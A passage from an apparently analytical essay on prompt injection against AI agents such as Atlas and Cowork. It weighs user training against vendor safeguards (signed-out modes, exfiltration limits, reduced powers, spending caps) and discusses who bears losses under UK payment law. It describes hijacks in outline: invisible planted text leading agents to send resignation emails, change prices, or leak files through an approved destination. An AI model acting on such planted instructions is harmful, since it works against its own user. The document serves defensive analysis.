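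The phishing trial tested a similar idea. It also let people fail safely and immediately offered them an explanation, 15,332 times in all, but their later behaviour changed little. A simulator would, however, hold people's attention for longer than ten seconds if they agreed to use it.

*TrainShield* (2026) describes a tool that offers a short security lesson when something risky happens on a person's computer. The timing is sensible, but the evaluation also relies on self-reports. Volunteers used the tool for about two weeks and then filled in a questionnaire, so the results mostly concern how aware they felt and whether they liked the tool.

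An employer could run a better test by giving half of its staff the simulator, waiting three months, and then planting a harmless instruction in everyone's inbox to see who stops the agent. It could also check which accounts each group had left connected. The connected accounts may matter more, because a person who never notices a hijack still loses less if the agent has access to fewer of them.

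### The argument against relying on users

Critics of the vendors' advice can argue, without dismissing teaching altogether, that even a well-taught user will struggle to notice a hijack. One reason is that the planted text is often invisible, so careful reading doesn't help.

Vendors can't count on users to spot every hijack by watching what the agent does next. Users can notice a hijack that produces a resignation letter, but one that only changes a price or a ranking involves no strange step. Few people in the 303-person experiment noticed anything wrong.

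Much then depends on how much expertise users need to recognise odd behaviour. When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, its help page advised users to "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) objected to this advice, saying it was not "fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to look for such signs.

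Willison's first session with Cowork illustrates the problem. Willison asked it to find unfinished blog posts that were nearly ready to publish. Cowork first ran a line of code that searched a folder for recently changed files, then made 44 searches of Willison's website. Willison inferred from the folder's address in the code that Anthropic was keeping the agent in a sealed-off environment. Most non-programmers would have learned nothing from that line, and they might have found 44 searches either thorough or alarming.

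Expertise doesn't guarantee caution either. Willison admits he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks off, and he thinks it will be hard to get people to take prompt injection seriously until there is a high-profile incident.

Anthropic's advice has since become more specific, and a non-programmer could spot the warning signs it now lists for Claude in Chrome. Most of the original Cowork tips, such as keeping financial documents away from the agent and limiting it to trusted sites, did not require users to recognize an attack. The objection is therefore strong against asking users to monitor an agent, but weaker against asking them to limit its access.

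Willison had made a broader complaint about Atlas a few months earlier, calling it "an unfair burden" to leave security decisions to users at all. This goes too far, because some of those decisions depend on things that only the user knows. A vendor can tell that an account is a mailbox, but it can't easily tell whether the user has abandoned it or relies on it to receive password resets for all their other accounts. If the vendor decided for everyone, its choice would be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

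Strict limits also take away useful functions. David Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington in April 2026 that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and that even fairly savvy users should not trust them in a browser that contains their credentials. Anyone who followed this advice could not use an agent for email. The researchers had no clear way to fix the problems they found without reducing what the browsers can do.

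Vendors can also reply that they don't rely on users alone. OpenAI lists user education and controls as one of six layers of defense, along with training the model, monitoring for attacks, technical protections, testing with simulated attacks, and paying outsiders who report flaws. It acknowledges that its tips for users may not prevent every injection. This fairly answers the charge that OpenAI leaves security to its users.

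The case for not relying on users is less convincing when one of the other layers leaves the decision to the user. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's update, the Atlas agent caught the planted resignation email and asked the user how to proceed. Almost anyone could answer that question correctly. But if an agent asked about the restructuring email, a user who only vaguely remembered last Thursday's meeting might well tell it to go ahead.

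*Are You Sure?* rightly describes the user as the last line of defence, since no technical safeguard is fully reliable. But its experiment shows how often this defence fails, which is a reason to leave users as few attacks as possible to catch.

### What each safeguard still asks of the user

Better models reduce the number of hijacks but can't rule them out. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. SQL injection attacks are an encouraging precedent. They peaked around 2010 and are now rare, thanks to better defaults and methods. This required developers, but not ordinary website visitors, to learn about the flaw.

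The safeguards for agents vary in how much they still require people to know:

| Safeguard | What the user still has to understand | What it leaves exposed or takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts signed out | Signing in lets a hijacker use the account too | Tasks that need an account |
| Separate browser profile | What a profile is, and which accounts to keep out of it | Any account the user adds |
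| Fixed limits on sending data out | Which routes remain open, and how to answer any confirmation request | Harmful actions that leak no data |
| Fewer powers after reading a stranger's text | Why the agent stops partway through a task | Many useful email tasks |
| Spending cap | How much they can afford to lose | Everything except money |

Starting the agent signed out takes users almost no effort at first, and Willison calls the Atlas version "very smart". But the protection lasts only until a task needs an account, when a person who has never heard of hijacking will see the login page as an obstacle and sign in. OpenAI meant Watch Mode to help at that point by making users watch while the agent is on sensitive sites, but it didn't seem to switch on when Willison tried it just after launch with an online bank and the programming site GitHub.

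A separate profile lasts longer because it never contains the user's everyday logins. The user still has to realise how much adding a mailbox to the profile would expose.

Limits on outgoing data, such as Lockdown Mode, require less knowledge from users once they are on. OpenAI also has a check, Safe Url, designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users who are asked still have to decide, but this is much easier than judging whether an agent looks suspicious, because people can recognise their own private details.

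Even a fixed limit can have a gap. Cowork launched with a short list of approved destinations for outgoing data. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported that PromptArmor had found a way to get files out through one of them. A limit on data might not stop a hijacked agent from sending a resignation letter, since the letter may contain nothing private and goes to someone the user already writes to.

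A stricter rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, would stop it. When a model processes text from someone, its powers should drop to what that person would have. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so an agent that had just read a stranger's email couldn't either. It could presumably still draft replies for the user to send, which would save much of the work. The user wouldn't need to understand prompt injection, but might well think the agent was broken.

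OpenAI's refund example also suggests a limit that users could set in terms they understand, such as letting an agent spend at most $50 a week. To choose the amount, users only have to know how much they can afford to lose, which the vendor can't know. They don't need to understand how hijacks work.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Regulators have said more about businesses' agents than about consumers'. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), says a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This helps a customer misled by a shop's agent, but it doesn't settle who pays when someone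 hijacks the customer's own agent.

UK rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a person into sending money, require the sender's bank or other payment provider to reimburse the customer in most cases. Regulators have given no guidance on how they would allocate losses from agent fraud, but Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that these rules might indicate their approach.

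The analogy isn't perfect. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that if a fraudster deceives an agent, the law may still treat the payment as authorised, even though the customer made no real decision about it. Tests such as reasonable care and gross negligence are also hard to apply, because they concern human behaviour. Without reform, these losses could be left uncovered by consumer protection, payment law and product responsibility.

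Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, says it is unclear whether the customer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* still treated the question as open in September 2026. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, describes a hypothetical case in which a hijacked agent makes a large transfer and the bank approves it because the login looks genuine. It knows of no established framework for dividing the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the bank.

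If the eventual rules require customers to show that they took reasonable care, a company could use a warning they ignored as evidence against them, so warnings would protect companies as well as users. If companies have to pay instead, they have more reason to build safeguards that work for people who have never heard of prompt injection. Customers would then have less reason to keep an agent away from their savings, but having them bear a modest share of each loss could preserve some of that incentive. Making companies pay most of the loss seems better, because they can change the defaults for everyone, while the phishing trials suggest that even repeated training changes users' behaviour only a little.
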